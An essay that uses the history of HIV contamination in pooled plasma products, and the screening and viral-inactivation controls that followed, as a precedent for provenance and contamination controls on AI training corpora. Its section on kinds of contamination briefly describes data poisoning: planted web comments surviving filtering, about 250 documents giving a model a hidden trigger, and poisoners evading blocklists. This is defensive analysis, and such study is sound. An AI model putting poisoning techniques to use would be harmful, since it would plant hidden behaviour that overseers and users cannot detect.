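# Pooled-plasma safety since the 1980s as a precedent for provenance and contamination controls on AI training data

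## Why pooling spreads contamination, in plasma and in training data

Drug manufacturers make medicines from the proteins in plasma, the liquid part of blood, including those that stop bleeding. One donor gives far too little for a commercial batch, so manufacturers mix donations from thousands of people into a pool. One infected donation can put a virus into every product made from that pool. HIV spread this way between about 1978 and 1985, infecting at least half of the roughly 16,000 Americans with haemophilia (an inherited lack of a clotting protein), according to the Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995). Regulators and manufacturers responded over the following years, and they now screen donors, test donations, treat the product to make viruses harmless, trace material back to its origin and hold each batch until it has passed its tests.

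Developers of large AI models also start from a pool. They first train a model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text or images that comes mostly from the web. No one has read more than a small fraction of it, and some contributors are careless and a few are hostile. The plasma controls are therefore a possible precedent for controls on training data, though how good a precedent depends on how similar the two kinds of pool are.

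### From donors to medicines

Manufacturers use two kinds of plasma. Source plasma comes from plasmapheresis, in which a machine draws blood, keeps the plasma and returns the cells to the donor. Recovered plasma comes from ordinary blood donations, after a blood bank removes the red cells and platelets.

The body replaces plasma faster than red cells, so people can give source plasma much more often than whole blood. *The Risk in Factor Concentrates*, a chapter from the Krever Commission, Canada's public inquiry into its contaminated blood supply, gives the American limits in the late 1970s and early 1980s as fifty-two plasma collections and six whole-blood donations per person per year. Collection centres paid almost everyone who gave source plasma, while recovered plasma came almost entirely from volunteers. Each year from 1982 to 1984, American centres collected more than 4 million litres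 of source plasma, and blood banks supplied about 1.4 million litres of recovered plasma.

Fractionation turns one pool of plasma into several medicines. The biochemist Edwin Cohn developed it for the US military in the 1940s, and manufacturers have added to it since. A plant typically begins by thawing frozen plasma slowly, to just above freezing point, so that a sludge settles out. The sludge is rich in factor VIII, the clotting protein that people with the most common form of haemophilia lack. The remaining liquid yields factor IX, which treats a rarer form. Staff then add cold alcohol in stages and adjust the acidity. Each stage separates out a different group of proteins, with antibodies (immunoglobulins) coming before albumin, which doctors use to restore blood volume. The whole run can take 7 to 12 months, according to *Plasma-derived medicinal products*, a 2026 review that Tuna and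 Simon wrote for the industry's trade association.

Starting plasma pools now hold about 2,000 to 4,000 litres. Manufacturers may also combine partly processed material from several pools, and Tuna and Simon estimate that one final container can hold protein from as many as 50,000 donors. During the HIV disaster, a lot of clotting factor (a numbered batch made in one run and released as a unit) drew on 1,000 to 20,000 donors or more.

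Some plasma products transmit viruses more readily than others. Clotting factors spread hepatitis and HIV widely. Immunoglobulins did so less often, and albumin, which Cohn had heated from the start, had a very good safety record. The risk therefore depends heavily on how the manufacturer treats the plasma after pooling, as well as on whether the pool is contaminated.

### From web pages to a corpus

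Many text corpora begin with data from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that fetches web pages and publishes them roughly once a month. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. The August crawl was similar in size and covered 33.1 million registered domains, as Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports. Earlier crawls had already visited about two-thirds of the August crawl's addresses, which is one reason a corpus built from many crawls contains many repeated pages.

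*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the later steps in unusual detail. The web part of its corpus, Dolma 3, started from 104 crawls that ended in December 2024. Software first extracted the text, discarding page code and formatting, which produced 252.6 billion documents. The developers then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites; pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, or had too many symbols; and pages in languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion documents.

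Deduplication came next, and its first pass removed exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the remaining documents. A second pass removed near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, and a third removed repeated passages from within the documents that were left. The web pool then held 9.7 billion documents.

The developers then used one classifier to score each document for quality and another to sort the documents into 24 topics. To set the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures and compared the results. They dropped the worst-scoring text and repeated the best, up to seven times. At this stage they also added code, mathematics and academic papers to the web pages. The finished mix has 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and about three-quarters of the tokens come from the web.

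Developers mean different things by "quality filtering". In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built another English corpus from Common Crawl and tried two sets of rules on the same 39.1 billion documents. The conventional thresholds kept 12.7 billion documents, and the team's looser ones kept 34.2 billion. Both were meant to find text that makes a better model. Only one of the nine quality scores the team devised concerns safety.

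Smaller projects often combine corpora that other people have already cleaned. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens from four public sources, one of which is itself a mixture of three. The developers relied mainly on the upstream releases' filters and did no further deduplication, so the mix still contains near-copies shared by two of the web sources. The result is a pool of pools, like a plasma product that combines material from several vessels. Any fault that the original filters missed in a popular upstream corpus passes into every mix that uses that corpus.

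### What counts as contamination in data

The contaminant that matters in plasma is an infectious agent, but in training data "contamination" covers at least five problems that have little in common except that the developer did not want the material.

Planted documents are the closest equivalent of an infection. In data poisoning, someone publishes text to change how a future model behaves. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated one way of doing this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* and found that text left in public comment sections can survive crawling, extraction and filtering.

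Illegal images, especially images of child sexual abuse, are a problem for anyone who holds a dataset containing them, regardless of what a model learns from them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers have found abusive and even illegal content in common pretraining datasets.

Hazardous knowledge means text that could help a reader do serious harm, for example by making a pathogen more dangerous. Such text may be accurate, lawful and written in good faith.

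Benchmark scores become unreliable when the questions and answers are in the training corpus, because a model can score well by having seen them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends comparing the corpus with known benchmarks. It also asks benchmark authors to put a "canary string", a unique run of characters, in their files so that developers can search for it.

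Unlabelled machine-written text is the most diffuse of the five. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, an article from Harvard's law and technology journal, describes the worry that models tend to degrade when they train repeatedly on their own output, and that such output makes up a growing share of the web. In medicine, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) modelled this loop and found that clinical data became more uniform and more likely to offer reassurance than a diagnosis. The experiment sped up the process, so real contamination may be slower.

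The label "contamination" can mislead when applied to training data. A virus in a plasma pool never helps a patient, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that harmful text in pretraining sometimes makes the resulting system safer and sometimes less safe.

### The probability that a pool is contaminated

Suppose that a fraction *p* of donors carry a virus and that a pool takes plasma from *n* of them. Any one donor is free of the virus with probability 1 − *p*. If one donor's infection has no bearing on another's, the probability that all *n* are free of it is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. In every other case the pool holds at least one infected contribution. So the probability of a contaminated pool is

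P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Blood specialists were using this equation by 1980, when one of them applied it to hepatitis in the journal *Vox Sanguinis*. *The Risk in Factor Concentrates* tabulates the results for a range of pools. A selection follows, in per cent.

| Infected donors | 2,000 donors in pool | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 33 | 86 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
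| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 63 | 86 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 4 | 18 | 33 | 63 | 86 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 39 | 63 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 |

If one donor in 10,000 is infected, a pool of 10,000 donors has a 63 per cent chance of contamination and a pool of 20,000 has an 86 per cent chance. The same few percentages recur in the table because, when *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of infected donors in the pool. The chance that a pool is uncontaminated, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is then very nearly e^(−*np*). The risk is therefore about 63 per cent whenever the expected number is one, whatever the size of the pool.

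Smaller pools help patients who need a single lot more than those who need many. If one donor in 10,000 is infected, as before, replacing one pool of 20,000 donors with ten pools of 2,000 cuts the risk for a patient who needs one lot from 86 per cent to 18 per cent. A person with severe haemophilia, though, uses many lots. After ten lots from ten separate groups of donors, that patient has received plasma from 20,000 donors, and the chance that at least one lot was contaminated is again 86 per cent.

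The equation also leaves out how many pools one donor can reach. In July 1983 Michael Rodell, a vice-president of the manufacturer Armour, told an American advisory committee that paid donors gave plasma 40 to 60 times a year on average. *The Risk in Factor Concentrates* records an estimate that, at that rate, four infected people could contaminate the entire world supply of factor VIII. Four such donors make 160 to 240 donations a year, and each donation may go into a different pool.

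### The same arithmetic for a corpus

Now suppose a corpus has a billion documents, about a quarter as many as Dolma 3's final mix, and one document in a million is bad. The expected number of bad documents is 1,000. The chance that there are none is e^(−1,000), which has more than 400 zeros before the first nonzero digit. For the corpus to have even a 50% chance of being clean, the rate would have to be about one in 1.4 billion.

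So a web-scale corpus almost certainly contains some contamination, and the useful questions are how much there is and what it does.

This changes what screening can achieve. In a plasma pool with one infected donor expected, a screen that catches 99 per cent of bad contributions would cut the risk of contamination from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. In the corpus, the same screen would leave about ten of the 1,000 bad documents, and the chance that at least one remains would still be above 99.99 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, a filter could miss no more than one bad document in 100,000. A corpus filter may still be well worth having, but its value has to come from reducing the number of bad documents.

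Independence is the weakest of the assumptions behind this argument. Infected donors clustered in particular cities and in prisons, and web documents cluster far more tightly. Li and colleagues found families of pages that share one template and differ only in a few values, such as salary calculators for each American state. Some of these families contained hundreds of thousands of documents. They also found that the deduplication software missed copies of the same page crawled at different times because the copies had small edits.

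When bad documents come in clusters, a corpus is less likely to contain any, but it contains more of them when it does. If they came only in sets of 1,000 near-copies, the billion-document corpus would still hold 1,000 bad documents, or one set, on average, but the chance that it held any would fall to 63 per cent. The web is probably not clustered enough to make a clean corpus likely. If whole domains, instead of pages, were the independent contributors, and one domain in a million was bad, the 33.1 million domains of the August 2026 crawl would include about 33 bad ones, and the probability of at least one would again be practically 1.

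The formula also takes *p* as given, which is reasonable for a virus because health authorities can estimate its prevalence and track it over time. But someone who plants documents can study how developers collect data, choose pages accordingly and publish as many as they need, so last year's rate is a poor guide to next year's.

Finally, the formula assumes that one bad contribution is enough to spoil the pool. That was nearly true of HIV in untreated plasma, but for documents it depends on the kind of contamination. A single illegal image can make a dataset unlawful to hold, while one leaked question affects one item on one test. The effect of machine-written text depends on its share of the dataset. The effect of planted documents depends on their number, and Graf and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 250 can be enough to give a model a hidden trigger. Corpus builders also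 change these quantities. Deduplication reduces a thousand copies of a document to one, while repeating high-scoring text could leave seven copies of a well-written bad document.

### The purpose of the comparison

Plasma manufacturers have run controls on a pooled and partly untrustworthy raw material for four decades, and the results can be checked. Tuna and Simon report no known transmission of HIV, hepatitis B or hepatitis C to haemophilia patients through these products since 1990. Training data has nothing comparable. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) argues that there are tools for separate parts of the problem but no complete system for recording where data came from. Although the plasma record doesn't show that bad training data is as deadly as HIV, it provides a list of controls with a known history. For each control, we can ask how it works,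 what evidence supports it and whether it could work on material from the web.

A limited search found no published work that develops this comparison seriously, though one may well exist. Writers on training data have tended to compare it to water. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Swimming in the AI Data Lake* (2023) likens a corpus to a lake found by a thirsty hiker who can't test the water or ask anyone about it. The hiker might canoe on the lake or risk a swim but would be unwise to drink from it, so the purity needed depends on the use. Long Finance's *Digital Backwash* cites John Snow, the physician who traced a London cholera outbreak to the Broad Street pump. Neither comparison includes donors, with whom plasma safety starts. A collection centre can question donors, test them and turn them away the next time, whereas a web page has an address but often no identifiable author.

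## HIV in clotting-factor concentrates, 1978 to 1985

Until 1983, American manufacturers of factor concentrates (the freeze-dried clotting proteins that people with haemophilia inject) relied on donor screening to keep viruses out, although it had already failed to stop hepatitis.

### The hepatitis warning

Doctors knew by 1943 that transfused blood and plasma could give patients hepatitis. Researchers discovered one of the viruses responsible, hepatitis B, in 1965. By 1968 they had a test for its surface antigen, a viral coat protein found in the blood of infected people. All American blood and plasma centres adopted the test between 1970 and 1972.

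The effect on the finished product looked excellent. *Product Treatment*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's report, reports US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tests of manufacturers' lots. Between 1972 and 1975, the share of lots with detectable antigen fell from 25 per cent to 3 per cent for factor VIII and from 67 per cent to 2 per cent for factor IX. The FDA required a more sensitive test from July 1975 and found no positive lots after that year.

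Concentrates continued to infect patients even when lots tested negative for hepatitis B. Some donors carried too little antigen for the test to detect, and even an undetectable amount of the virus in a lot could transmit the disease. In 1976 about 80 per cent of people with haemophilia had antibodies from past hepatitis B infection. Patients also caught a second disease, which doctors called non-A, non-B hepatitis because neither known virus caused it. Once centres had excluded most carriers of hepatitis B, this second disease accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the remaining hepatitis cases. No one could test for it until researchers identified the hepatitis C virus at the end of the 1980s.

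Patients, doctors, manufacturers and regulators all tolerated this in return for longer lives for patients. Bruce Evatt, who ran the division of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) that investigated AIDS in haemophilia, describes the gains in *The tragic history of AIDS in the hemophilia population, 1982–1984* (2006). In the early twentieth century, people with haemophilia lived to 27 on average. Plasma transfusions had raised life expectancy for severe haemophilia to about 40 by 1960, and with concentrates, which patients could inject at home, it reached 60 by 1980.

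Hepatitis seemed a manageable risk of treatment with concentrates. Most adults who caught hepatitis B never became noticeably ill, and their doctors assumed they were then immune. A vaccine was in development and became available in 1982. Early studies of non-A, non-B hepatitis suggested that it was mild, but later ones found that it often led to cirrhosis (Farrugia 2025, *Pathogen Safety Issues Around the “Blood Scandals” 1995–2024*). Albert Farrugia is a plasma scientist and former Australian regulator who caught two infections from concentrates himself.

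Failing to treat clotting-factor concentrates for hepatitis turned out to be much more harmful than it had seemed, because the processes that destroy hepatitis viruses also destroy HIV. *Product Treatment* concludes that manufacturers could have developed heat treatment before 1980 and so prevented many cases of AIDS. It also finds that hardly anyone had pressed them to develop it.

### The first cases

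Early in 1982 a doctor telephoned Evatt about a patient with haemophilia who had died of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that rarely occurs unless the immune system has failed. The usual drug for it was available only from the CDC, so Evatt's staff watched for further requests. One came from Denver in June and another from Ohio in July, and the CDC published the three cases on 16 July.

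People with hemophilia were falling ill in the same way as gay men, injecting drug users and Haitian immigrants. The leading non-infectious explanations, such as inhaled amyl nitrite, could apply only to gay men. Bruce Evatt of the CDC reasoned that all four groups shared a high risk of blood-borne diseases.

On 27 July the CDC presented this reasoning to blood banks, manufacturers, patients' organisations, gay organisations and other federal agencies, hoping they would agree to stop high-risk groups from donating, but they did not. The blood industry objected to spending millions of dollars because of three patients. Gay organisations feared that exclusion would stigmatise their members without proof that those members were transmitting anything. Haemophilia groups feared a return to the crippling bleeds of the years before concentrates, and the FDA doubted that AIDS was a single disease.

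By December the CDC had confirmed four more cases in people with haemophilia. A San Francisco infant had developed AIDS after transfusions from 19 donors, one of whom later proved to have the disease. Links between donors and recipients were hard to establish because some blood banks, citing confidentiality, refused to identify the donors whose blood had gone to patients with AIDS.

### Excluding donors

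At an informal meeting on 13 December 1982, Dennis Donohue, who oversaw blood products at the FDA, asked the four American manufacturers to stop using plasma from prisons and from New York, San Francisco and the Hollywood area of Los Angeles. All four complied. The Canadian Red Cross had stopped collecting in prisons in 1971 because so many inmates carried hepatitis B, so the request about prisons could have come much earlier.

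Donohue's request did not depend on donors' answers, but within a week one of the four manufacturers, Alpha Therapeutic, went further and told its collectors to ask donors whether they injected drugs, had lived in Haiti or, if male, had sex with men. *The Risk in Factor Concentrates* reports that 308 people said yes to one of these questions in the first three weeks, and that even more withdrew without giving a reason. The questions clearly removed some high-risk donors, but Alpha had no test to check the answers, so it is unknown how many others lied.

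On 13 January 1983 the blood banks' three main organisations jointly declared that "direct or indirect questions about a donor's sexual preference are inappropriate". They recommended asking instead about symptoms such as night sweats, fevers and weight loss. Those questions could find donors who were already ill, but the CDC had warned a month earlier that a donor might carry the agent for a long time before symptoms appeared.

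This mattered to people with haemophilia because, according to Evatt, more than 20 per cent of the plasma in concentrates came from blood banks that would not screen donors in this way. A manufacturer could question its own donors carefully and still mix their plasma with plasma from donors no one had questioned.

On 24 March 1983 the FDA issued guidelines for all blood and plasma centres. Staff were to tell high-risk groups not to donate and to ask every donor about symptoms. These were formally recommendations, but the centres treated them as orders. A lot of concentrate usually took about six months from the start of processing to release, and the plasma had been in storage before that, so the guidelines did not affect the concentrates on sale until the autumn.

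The Canadian Red Cross faced no such pressure. Canada's Bureau of Biologics regulated the collection of source plasma but required nothing of the Red Cross in 1983 or 1984, and *The Risk in Factor Concentrates* found no record that the Bureau considered doing so. The Red Cross issued a press release asking high-risk groups not to donate and relied on volunteers' sense of responsibility. It promised to add questions about symptoms but never did. It produced a pamphlet in May 1984, but some centres did not hand it out and others did so only after taking the blood. In September 1983 a small commercial plasma centre in Halifax had written to the Bureau describing its own, much stricter checks, but the Bureau did not ask whether the Red Cross should do the same.

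### The surrogate test

There was no test for the AIDS agent, so the alternative was a surrogate test, which looks for something that tends to accompany the contaminant. At a public meeting in Atlanta on 4 January 1983, Donald Francis of the CDC proposed testing donations for antibodies to the core of the hepatitis B virus. These antibodies show that a person has had hepatitis B at some time, and hepatitis B spreads by the same routes as AIDS.

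*The Risk in Factor Concentrates* cites a study in which 90 per cent of AIDS patients had the antibody, while the Institute of Medicine gives 88 per cent. The figures Evatt used in 1982 also come to about 88 per cent across 136 patients, and they include comparison groups.

| Group | People tested | Positive for core antibody (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS: gay and bisexual men | 93 | 88 |
| AIDS: injecting drug users | 21 | 100 |
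| AIDS: Haitians | 15 | 87 |
| AIDS: others | 7 | 43 |
| No AIDS: gay and bisexual men | 149 | 79 |
| No AIDS: Haitians | 116 | 36 |
| Ordinary controls | not given | 5 |

Gay men without AIDS were nearly as likely to test positive as gay men who had it, so the test in effect identified people from high-risk groups. It did so without asking them, which was useful given the dispute over questioning donors. It would also have turned away one ordinary donor in twenty.

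To estimate the test's effect roughly, suppose that one donor in 2,000 carried HIV and that the test caught 88 per cent of them. That detection rate is generous, because many carriers were still well. Among 100,000 donors, the test would exclude 44 of the 50 carriers and about 5,000 uninfected people. A pool of 10,000 donors would then contain an average of 0.6 carriers instead of five, and its risk of contamination would fall from 99 per cent to 45 per cent. That would help a patient who needed only one lot, but a patient who used ten would still have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposure to the virus.

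Farrugia writes that the risk of catching HIV from an ordinary transfusion dropped steeply as centres turned away high-risk donors, well before a test for HIV existed. Users of pooled concentrates did not benefit in the same way, because the few infected donations that remained were enough to contaminate the lots.

When the FDA's advisory committee on blood products considered the test in December 1983, opponents objected mainly on grounds of supply and fairness. They argued that it would exclude too many healthy donors, especially in ethnic groups where hepatitis B was common. Donohue recommended the test anyway. The manufacturers' representatives had met beforehand and agreed to propose a task force instead. A representative of Cutter, one of the manufacturers, called the proposal "a delaying tactic" in an internal memorandum. The committee accepted it, and Rodell, the Armour vice-president,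 became chair of the task force.

A majority of the task force opposed the surrogate test in March 1984 and again in July. By then scientists had identified the virus, and some former supporters of surrogate testing preferred to wait for a specific test, which the government had predicted within six months. The specific test reached the market in March 1985, fifteen months after Donohue's recommendation. A few blood banks around San Francisco introduced the surrogate test in the spring and summer of 1984. Cutter introduced it at its own plasma centres that April, within four months of the memorandum, so the practical obstacles cannot have been overwhelming.

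### When to withdraw a lot

In May 1983 the manufacturer Hyland recalled a batch of factor VIII after learning that one of its donors had developed AIDS. No agreed rule existed for such cases. The National Hemophilia Foundation, the American patients' organisation, advised its members that the recall should not change their treatment.

On 19 July, the FDA's advisory committee debated whether manufacturers should have to withdraw a lot automatically if any donor had AIDS or was suspected of having it. The foundation's medical advisers wanted this rule. The manufacturers' association warned about shortages, as did the foundation's medical director, Louis Aledort, speaking for himself. The committee advised the FDA to decide case by case.

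If Rodell was right that four infected donors could contaminate the world's supply of factor VIII, a few diagnoses could have forced manufacturers to withdraw most of the product patients depended on, causing a serious shortage. But his estimate was an even stronger argument for excluding such donors before they gave plasma, because a recall could begin only when a donor became ill. That might be years after infection, and by then the donor's plasma could have gone into dozens of pools.

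### The antibody test

Scientists in Paris isolated HIV in 1983, and American researchers showed in April 1984 that it caused AIDS. The FDA licensed the first two tests for HIV antibodies in March 1985, and all American blood and plasma centres then adopted them.

The first HIV tests detected 96 to 98 per cent of infected samples, according to the Institute of Medicine. They could not detect an infection during the window period, the first six to eight weeks, when a donor is infectious but has not yet made antibodies. A person giving plasma once a week, the most that American rules allowed, could make six to eight donations in that time.

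Even this much better test would not have made untreated concentrates safe. If it caught 97 per cent of carriers in the example above, the risk would fall to 14 per cent for one lot but would still be 78 per cent over ten lots.

The epidemic among people with haemophilia was ending before the HIV test arrived, because manufacturers had begun to heat their products. Evatt reports that little unheated factor VIII was in use by the start of 1985, although the Canadian Red Cross kept distributing it until that summer. In a later study of 2,772 American males with haemophilia, none of those born in or after 1985 had HIV. Testing was still important because early heat treatments could not always inactivate the virus in heavily contaminated plasma. Farrugia notes that some companies kept using stored, untested plasma after the test became available.

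### How many people HIV infected

By American estimates, about half of all people with haemophilia caught HIV. Evatt puts the share at more than 50 per cent, and *Evidence of HIV exposure and transient seroreactivity* puts it at roughly half of an estimated 17,000 people.

The British share looks much lower. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) estimates that about 1,250 people with bleeding disorders caught HIV, or 21 to 31 per cent of the 4,000 to 6,000 in the country at any one time. Much of the gap probably comes from who is counted, since the British total includes people with other bleeding disorders and people who rarely needed treatment. Ludlam's *UK Infected Blood Inquiry* (2026) puts the number of patients treated each year at about 2,500, and 1,250 is half of that.

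The risk also varied within each country. By October 1984, the American rate of AIDS was 3.6 per 1,000 among people who lacked factor VIII and 0.6 per 1,000 among those who lacked factor IX. People with severe haemophilia bleed more often, so they used more lots of concentrate. Their infection rate must therefore have been above the national average, and the rate among people with mild disease below it.

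Using local volunteers' plasma did not guarantee safety. Patients at Edinburgh's haemophilia centre received only products made from Scottish donations. One batch used there in the spring of 1984 infected 15 of its 33 recipients with HIV, when Scotland had no reported AIDS cases in the general population. Farrugia reports that Australia restricted its patients to concentrate made from domestic plasma at a state-owned plant, and many of them still caught HIV.

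About 380 of the 1,250 British patients were children. Three-quarters of the 1,250 have died. Between 1970 and 1987, 122 pupils with haemophilia attended Treloar's, an English school with its own haemophilia centre. The Infected Blood Inquiry understands that only about 30 of them are still alive.

### Blame and the case for the defence

The American, Canadian and British inquiries all criticised the people in charge for waiting to act. The Infected Blood Inquiry found that British authorities had looked for conclusive proof of the cause of AIDS when they should have asked whether there was a real risk that blood transmitted it. Horace Krever, who led the Canadian commission, said in 1997 that "if harm can occur, it should be assumed that it will occur." The Institute of Medicine advised the FDA to require partial measures when a risk was real but not yet proven, provided that the measures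 carried little risk of their own.

They also blamed regulators for leaving safety to others. The American committee found that the FDA had been complacent about hepatitis and had let manufacturers decide how quickly to pursue virus inactivation. It also found that officials in 1983 too readily accepted that the risk of AIDS was low. That June, the blood banks had estimated the risk at about one case per million patients transfused.

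Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry found that from 1973 the authorities licensed imported concentrates that they understood to carry more hepatitis than domestic treatments. It also faulted them for failing to produce enough concentrate at home, allowing larger plasma pools and continuing to collect blood in prisons. In July 1983 they decided not to suspend imports, and they did not keep that decision under review. Doctors often did not tell patients about the risks, or even that they had been infected with HIV. In France, officials delayed both the HIV test and heat-treated factor VIII to benefit French companies. Courts there convicted several decision-makers, and two leaders of the blood service went to prison.

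Ludlam, whose centre was criticised by the British inquiry, argues that the inquiry judged the 1980s with hindsight. The cause of AIDS was in doubt until the spring of 1984. In February 1984 a leading British virologist still thought that repeated doses of foreign protein might be overwhelming patients' immune systems. Few patients were ill, whereas untreated bleeding could cripple or kill. In July 1983 a group of British experts considered halting imports but concluded that there would not be enough treatment without them. An earlier Scottish inquiry found in 2015 that little could have been done differently.

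The low number of cases is the weakest part of this defence. British haemophilia doctors predicted two to four cases of AIDS among their patients by the end of 1984, and there were three. The forecast was accurate but a poor guide to the danger, because by then most of the 1,250 patients already had the virus. Both the forecast and the blood banks' figure of one in a million counted only people who had become ill, and AIDS could take years to develop after infection.

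Ludlam's argument about timing is much stronger. Tests on stored blood later showed that half of the people with haemophilia who caught HIV had done so by mid-1982, when the CDC reported the first three cases, and three-quarters by mid-1983. Stopping imports in July 1983 could therefore have prevented at most about a quarter of the British infections. That is still some 300 people, but even a prompt response to AIDS would have come too late for most of those infected.

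The first known HIV infections in people with haemophilia date from 1978 in the United States and 1979 in Britain. By then, everyone involved knew that concentrates spread hepatitis. That risk alone was reason enough to use smaller pools, stop collecting plasma in prisons and start work on heat treatment earlier. The most damaging decisions were probably those of the 1970s, when hepatitis seemed a tolerable risk.

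The starting date still affects survivors. Britain's compensation scheme excluded people who had caught HIV before 1982. In July 2025 the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Additional Report on Compensation* called this illogical and unjust and asked the government to remove the cutoff.

### Screening the sources of a corpus

None of these inquiries dealt with data, so any lesson for AI developers rests on analogy. The plasma case suggests that screening sources depends on the sources answering honestly, the screeners knowing what to ask, and someone having the power to require the screening.

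Reliance on donors' honesty is the hardest part of the precedent to carry over to training data. Most high-risk donors had no wish to hurt anyone, and many stopped donating when they learned of the danger. A website's declaration that its text is lawful or written by people could work in the same way for publishers who want to cooperate, but it wouldn't stop someone who plants documents on purpose. Excluding whole sources doesn't require trust, and the blocklists of spam and adult sites used for Dolma 3 resemble Donohue's list of cities and prisons. But blocklists are easier to evade, because a poisoner can post in the comment section of a respectable site, while an infected donor couldn't easily go to a safer city to donate.

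Screening for a known contaminant can also remove an unknown one if the two tend to occur in the same sources. Banning prison plasma because of hepatitis B would also have kept out some HIV before anyone knew the virus existed. AI developers can't assume that quality scores for training data offer similar protection, because a planted document can be well written.

A developer can reject any page of training data, just as a manufacturer could refuse any plasma. But the manufacturers kept buying from blood banks that did not ask donors whether they belonged to a high-risk group, and the FDA's March 1983 guidelines did not require the banks to ask. A developer who uses a corpus assembled by others relies on their screening in much the same way, and may not know what they checked.

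AI developers have an advantage over plasma manufacturers because they can remove a bad source's documents from the stored corpus before the next training run. This works only if the corpus records where each document came from. No one could take a single donor's plasma back out of a pool, and plasma collected under the old rules was still reaching patients months after the rules changed.

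## Heat and solvent-detergent treatment of plasma products

Donor screening reduced the amount of virus entering the pools but could not keep it all out, so manufacturers needed a way to destroy viruses after mixing the plasma. Virus inactivation, a manufacturing step that makes viruses non-infectious, treats the whole batch, so manufacturers don't have to know which donation carried a virus, or whether any did.

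### How the methods work

Every inactivation method depends on a physical difference between the virus and the protein the patient needs. The difference is clearest in solvent-detergent treatment. HIV and the hepatitis B and C viruses have a fatty outer envelope, which carries the proteins they use to infect cells. A solvent and a detergent together dissolve the envelope, so the virus can no longer infect cells. Factor VIII has no envelope and remains intact. Tuna and Simon give a common recipe of 0.3 per cent solvent and 1 per cent detergent at 24°C for four to six hours. Staff also have to filter the liquid, because viruses can survive inside clumps, and remove the chemicals afterwards.

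Heat is less selective because it damages the proteins and genetic material of a virus, and factor VIII is itself a fragile protein. In pasteurisation, manufacturers heat the protein in solution at 60°C for 10 hours, adding sucrose and the amino acid glycine to stabilise it. In dry heating, they freeze-dry the concentrate first and heat the powder. Early versions were much milder, but manufacturers now typically dry-heat at 80°C for 72 hours or at 100°C for 30 minutes, and they have to control how much moisture remains in the powder.

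### Yield, price and delay

Cohn's albumin had been pasteurised since the 1940s, but factor VIII could not withstand the same treatment until the German company Behringwerke found suitable stabilisers. Behringwerke began work in 1977 and obtained a German licence in May 1981. According to *Product Treatment*, the company put its loss of factor VIII at about 50 per cent, while American manufacturers who tried the process reported losses of 90 per cent or more. The Institute of Medicine could not explain the difference.

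The dispute mattered because plasma was scarce. A manufacturer that loses half its factor VIII needs twice as much plasma to treat the same number of patients, and one that loses 90 per cent needs ten times as much. Behringwerke's product cost about ten times as much as untreated concentrate. That price fits the American figure better than the company's own, although small-scale production probably also raised it. Farrugia puts the overall yield at under 15 per cent of the factor VIII in the starting plasma, which also reflects losses at other stages.

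Behringwerke made enough heat-treated factor VIII concentrate for about 50 patients in 1981 and 100 in 1982. German insurers paid for it only in special circumstances, and the company kept making unheated concentrate as well. Some doctors suspected that the stabilisers would protect the virus as well as the protein. Others feared that heat would alter factor VIII enough for patients to develop inhibitors, antibodies that stop the treatment from working. The second worry was reasonable. In 1992 French and Dutch investigators reported a high rate of inhibitors among patients who had used one European manufacturer's virus-inactivated product.

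American manufacturers developed their processes separately. Antitrust law and commercial secrecy discouraged them from comparing results. The Institute of Medicine found no sign that the National Institutes of Health had funded any research on inactivating hepatitis viruses in 1982 or 1983. The FDA licensed the first heated factor VIII in March 1983 and the others early in 1984.

| Manufacturer | Process | Applied | Licensed |
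|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter (Hyland) | Dry heat, 60°C for 72–74 hours | June 1982 | March 1983 |
| Armour | Dry heat, 60°C for 30 hours | December 1982 | January 1984 |
| Cutter | Pasteurisation, 60°C for 10 hours | August 1983 | January 1984 |
| Alpha | Powder heated in a solvent, 60°C for 20 hours | December 1982 | February 1984 |
| Cutter | Dry heat, 68°C for 72 hours | November 1983 | February 1984 |

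More than half of the haemophilia patients who would catch HIV already had it when the first treated product was licensed. The companies had all designed their processes to kill hepatitis viruses, and several had applied for licences before anyone knew that a virus caused AIDS.

Farrugia argues that if Britain's public manufacturers had adopted pasteurisation at the yields then possible, most British patients with factor VIII deficiency would have gone without treatment. This is a serious argument against pasteurisation, but a weaker defence of the whole industry's delay before 1982, because an Alpha memorandum of September 1982 put the loss of potency with stabilisers such as sucrose at less than 20 per cent. Manufacturers could probably have reached that figure sooner if they had started sooner.

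Edward Shanbrom, who had helped develop factor VIII concentrates at Hyland, proposed treating plasma with detergent, without heat, before fractionation. No manufacturer adopted the method. Some doubted the evidence that it killed hepatitis B, and treating plasma at that stage would have required manufacturers to relicense every product made from it. Shanbrom asked Armour and the CDC to test the method in chimpanzees, then the only way to show that a product was free of infectious hepatitis, but was told that there were too few animals and that the work was not a priority. Bernard Horowitz's group at the New York Blood Center published its solvent-detergent method in 1985, and clinical results followed in 1988.

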